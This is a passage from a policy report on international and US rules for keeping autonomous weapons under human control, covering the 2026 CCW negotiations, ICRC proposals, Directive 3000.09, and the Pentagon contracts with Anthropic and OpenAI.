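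These precautions cap the number of wrong strikes, which is what matters most when a fault repeats across a fleet. They help less when the danger is how an opponent interprets a single strike. A drone allowed to patrol ten kilometres of border for one hour and fire once can do very little damage, but in a crisis one destroyed radar could be enough to start a war. The leaders who would have to decide on the war should then also decide whether to activate the drone, even though a local commander could make that decision on an ordinary day.

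## Rules adopted and proposed to keep force under human control

Some rules reserve a decision for particular people. For example, a rule that political leaders must approve every patrol by an armed drone on a tense border leaves the other decisions to the drone and its operators. Other rules restrict in advance what a weapon may do once activated, require that someone be able to stop it, or ban a kind of weapon altogether. These rules prevent different losses of control, so a state could follow one strictly and still lose control in a way that another would have prevented.

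### Reserving a decision for a person

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding is political and not legally binding. It addresses the gravest loss of control, a nuclear strike that no leader has ordered, but does not restrict software that might convince a leader that an attack is coming.

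For other weapons, the most demanding proposals require a person to choose each target. A commander could then not send a munition to find launchers she has not seen. A milder rule lets software choose a target but requires a person to review it before the attack. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that negotiators removed such a requirement from the expert group's text in September 2026. According to the Post's anonymous sources, American and Russian diplomats led the rewriting behind closed doors in the last 15 hours of talks.

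That requirement might have covered targeting software such as Maven as well as autonomous weapons. It would not by itself have saved the school in Minab, because people apparently approved that target based on an outdated label. A rule that reserves a decision for a person must also specify what that person has to check, such as recent satellite images.

### Limits set before activation

The ICRC proposes limits for every autonomous weapon that it would not ban outright:

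| Limit on | Loss of control it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | The target's legal status changes after launch | The weapon mistakes something else for the target |
| Duration | The user's information goes out of date | Changes within the time allowed |
| Area | The user does not know what the weapon will meet | Objects that enter the area |
| Scale | One decision or one fault leads to many strikes | A single strike that starts a war |
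| Situation | Nobody weighs the harm to civilians nearby | Civilians who arrive unnoticed |

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose such buses carry soldiers for an hour on average and are equally likely to return to civilian use at any moment, however long they have carried them. If a weapon strikes half an hour after launch, there is a 39 per cent chance that the bus is civilian again.

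Limiting weapons to objectives that are military by nature would have done little to help the commander who sent a weapon after ten rocket launchers among 1,000 lorries. Launchers are military by nature, but her weapon mistook lorries for them, and lorries made up about two thirds of its matches. Addressing such recognition errors requires a limit on area or situation. The limit to objectives by nature also has a military disadvantage, because armies often want to attack things that are military only by use, such as a house with a command post inside. The December 2025 draft included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

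A limit on scale can fail if it applies only to each weapon. If each weapon may strike only once but a headquarters launches 40 a day, there can still be 40 strikes a day on targets that nobody chose. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reports that the June draft limited how many engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously and that the adopted text does not. Such a cap could have stopped one faulty drone from firing all its missiles, but it could not have stopped a whole fleet with the same fault from striking.

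States had already accepted the general idea of limits. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The harder question is whether a treaty should set these limits or leave them to each commander.

Hankyoreh 21 reports that states also deleted the rule that a weapon must not substantially change its targets or mission parameters without a person's involvement. But some weaker wording may have survived, because a United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the group adopted its report.

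### Supervision and shut-off

The ICRC also wants effective supervision and timely deactivation, because limits fixed at launch don't let a commander stop the weapon if she learns ten minutes later that a ceasefire has begun.

In the expert group, one delegation objected to wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". According to a United Nations transcript, the delegation thought this wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. The practical worry is fair, because an enemy can jam the link between the operator and the weapon. But a person can be able to stop a weapon without constantly controlling it, just as a train passenger can pull the emergency brake without driving the train.

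Rules can also cover what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets in that situation, though they could still attack targets an operator had already selected. This prevents jamming from turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

A shut-off does not need a radio, as the law on mines shows. Amended Protocol II requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails in one mine in ten, the back-up must therefore disable at least 99 per cent of those left.

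An autonomous drone could carry a similar timer set to minutes instead of months. Jamming would not defeat the timer, which would limit how long an error could continue. But a timer can't respond to a ceasefire. Someone still has to be in contact with the drone to stop it for a reason nobody foresaw.

### Banning a kind of weapon

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. States could not develop or use a weapon designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers it, or one whose target profile represents people. The wording of the first condition closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ban would prevent a weapon from selecting a person whom no human has considered and who may be trying to surrender.

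The ICRC also fears that outside war, police might use such weapons, even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups might acquire or modify them. Both dangers are reasons to ban development as well as use, because restrictions on how armies fight would not address them.

Such a ban would be hard to verify, since a drone that hunts tanks may need only a different target profile to hunt soldiers, and inspectors examining the aircraft might see no difference. Some profiles would also be hard to classify. A profile based on a motorcycle's engine heat does not obviously represent a person, but a strike would kill the rider. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice", which covers the motorcycle case more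 clearly.

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict or explain. The June draft prohibited using a weapon when its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It separately required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work.

Hankyoreh 21 reports that in September, Russia, India and Israel said terms in these provisions such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, including one of predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it, which seems a sufficient answer, because engineers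 can test a weapon in foreseeable conditions even if they cannot test it in every condition.

Israel objected more strongly to the prohibition, arguing that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States called the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria answered that the provision fully reflected existing duties and that no delegation had objected to it before. If the provision was redundant, deleting it did not change the law, but a government could later cite the deletion as evidence that the law does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects.

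### What the expert group agreed

By the time the expert group adopted its report in September, states had kept the general requirement of control and removed much of the detail:

| Provision in the earlier drafts | Loss of control it addressed | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | People have no real influence over an attack | Kept, in a different order |
| Cap on autonomous engagements | One activation leads to many strikes | Removed |
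| Prediction, reliability, tracing and explanation | Users cannot tell how the weapon will behave, or why it did | Removed |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Users cannot tell what harm the weapon will do | Removed |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Unsuitable weapons reach the battlefield | Removed |

Part of the predictability requirement remains. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Chair describes a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text covers only the law of armed conflict, while an earlier version covered all international law. The change excludes the police use that concerns the ICRC.

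The drafts' main phrase on control had been "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* gives the background to this wording. In May 2025 the Chair asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or sometimes allows people to exercise control beforehand. "Context-appropriate" was compatible with both answers, so an operator ready to override a ship's gun might meet the standard, and so might a commander who only sets a munition's search area.

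The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed in March 2026 for binding language that would require human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. Pakistan had tried to define the two terms. According to Hankyoreh 21, it took judgement to mean deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether attackers have taken feasible precautions, and control to mean the ability to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

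The group settled on "control and human judgement", the order that the Chair and Türkiye used when describing the text. Pakistan and Portugal had wanted to keep "human judgement and control", because in the new order "human" describes only the judgement, so a machine could exercise the control. That reading is plausible, since engineers routinely describe an autopilot as controlling an aircraft.

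According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text before the group adopted it. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The Chair agreed to record the statement, and nobody else asked to speak. That silence does not show that the others agreed, but the wording seems compatible with Türkiye's interpretation. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting. It said human control was important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

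Austria told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity and warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Its worry is well founded, because a requirement of control that doesn't specify functions leaves unclear which ones a machine may perform. The commander hunting launchers may need to know whether she can let the weapon choose one. The phrase "control and human judgement" could mean that she can, because control before launch is enough, or that she can't, because she must make a judgement about the particular vehicle.

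States have left the rule vague because they disagree about what a person must decide, not because a more specific rule would be too difficult to draft. A text could, for example, require a person to choose every human target while allowing a machine to choose among incoming missiles. This would address the argument that the rule must be vague because it has to cover both a gun protecting a ship and a munition searching a town.

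### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's text has no legal force of its own. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on states to complete it "with a view to future negotiations". The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what would follow.

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. They included just over half of the Convention's parties (70 of 128). Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that all of them support.

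Jurist identifies Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the group seeking a binding protocol. Treaty supporters argued that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian benefits and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

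A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the Convention's full title begins with almost the same words as the second phrase. By half past three, states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions".

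The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Keeping the word "negotiate" in the mandate would probably have made less difference than the struggle over it suggests, because Russia could still have vetoed the outcome. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the group could now spend two years on a text that only describes good practice and still fulfil the mandate.

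Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must pursue them outside the Convention. Canada and its allies did this for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, when talks under the Convention produced restrictions but no ban. The resulting treaty shows that a majority can act without the major powers, but its reach is limited because the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack.

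### The American review procedure

US Directive 3000.09 controls autonomous weapons mainly by requiring senior officials to approve them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

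At the first stage, the officials consider whether the design will let commanders exercise appropriate judgement and whether the weapon can complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. At the second stage, they need evidence from realistic tests, along with suitable training and controls that operators can understand. Lawyers must review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings can trigger a new senior review.

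The procedure is meant to keep the armed forces from fielding a weapon whose behaviour nobody has properly examined. But the directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

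Reviewers also have to decide which components count as part of a weapon. EJIL: Talk! points out that the expert group's definition can cover a changing network in which a sensor finds a target, software validates it and a separate weapon fires. Components that are not weapons might then need legal review because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Reviewing only the munition would reveal little about which targets the network will select.

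The rules may soon change. President Trump ordered an update, but Yu reported in late September that it had not yet appeared. The Washington Post noted that the 2023 directive contains safeguards similar to some of those removed from the UN text. A revision could drop the directive's safeguards too, or keep them as national policy while the United States continues to oppose them as international law.

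### What the AI companies' contracts restrict

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He accepted that they might one day be necessary, but said current models were not reliable enough. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The lawsuits that followed are about that designation and do not address what counts as an autonomous weapon.

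OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 and published part of it. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

Anthropic's restriction depends on which functions the machine performs, so it would apply even if the government considered the weapon lawful. OpenAI's depends on rules set by others, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not a person's approval of each target. OpenAI's clause may therefore prohibit very little beyond what the Pentagon already prohibits. OpenAI said that a later revision of the policies would not loosen the agreement, because it refers to those in force when it was signed, but this only preserves the existing standard.

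OpenAI also relied on a technical limit, providing its models only through the cloud and not for installation on devices such as drones. This would keep a model from guiding a munition that has lost its connection. But the model could still be part of an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition, which can include software at a distant headquarters that chooses the weapon's targets.

Neither company's restriction on autonomous weapons would have stopped the American military from using Claude with Maven during the strikes on Iran, as long as people formally chose the targets.
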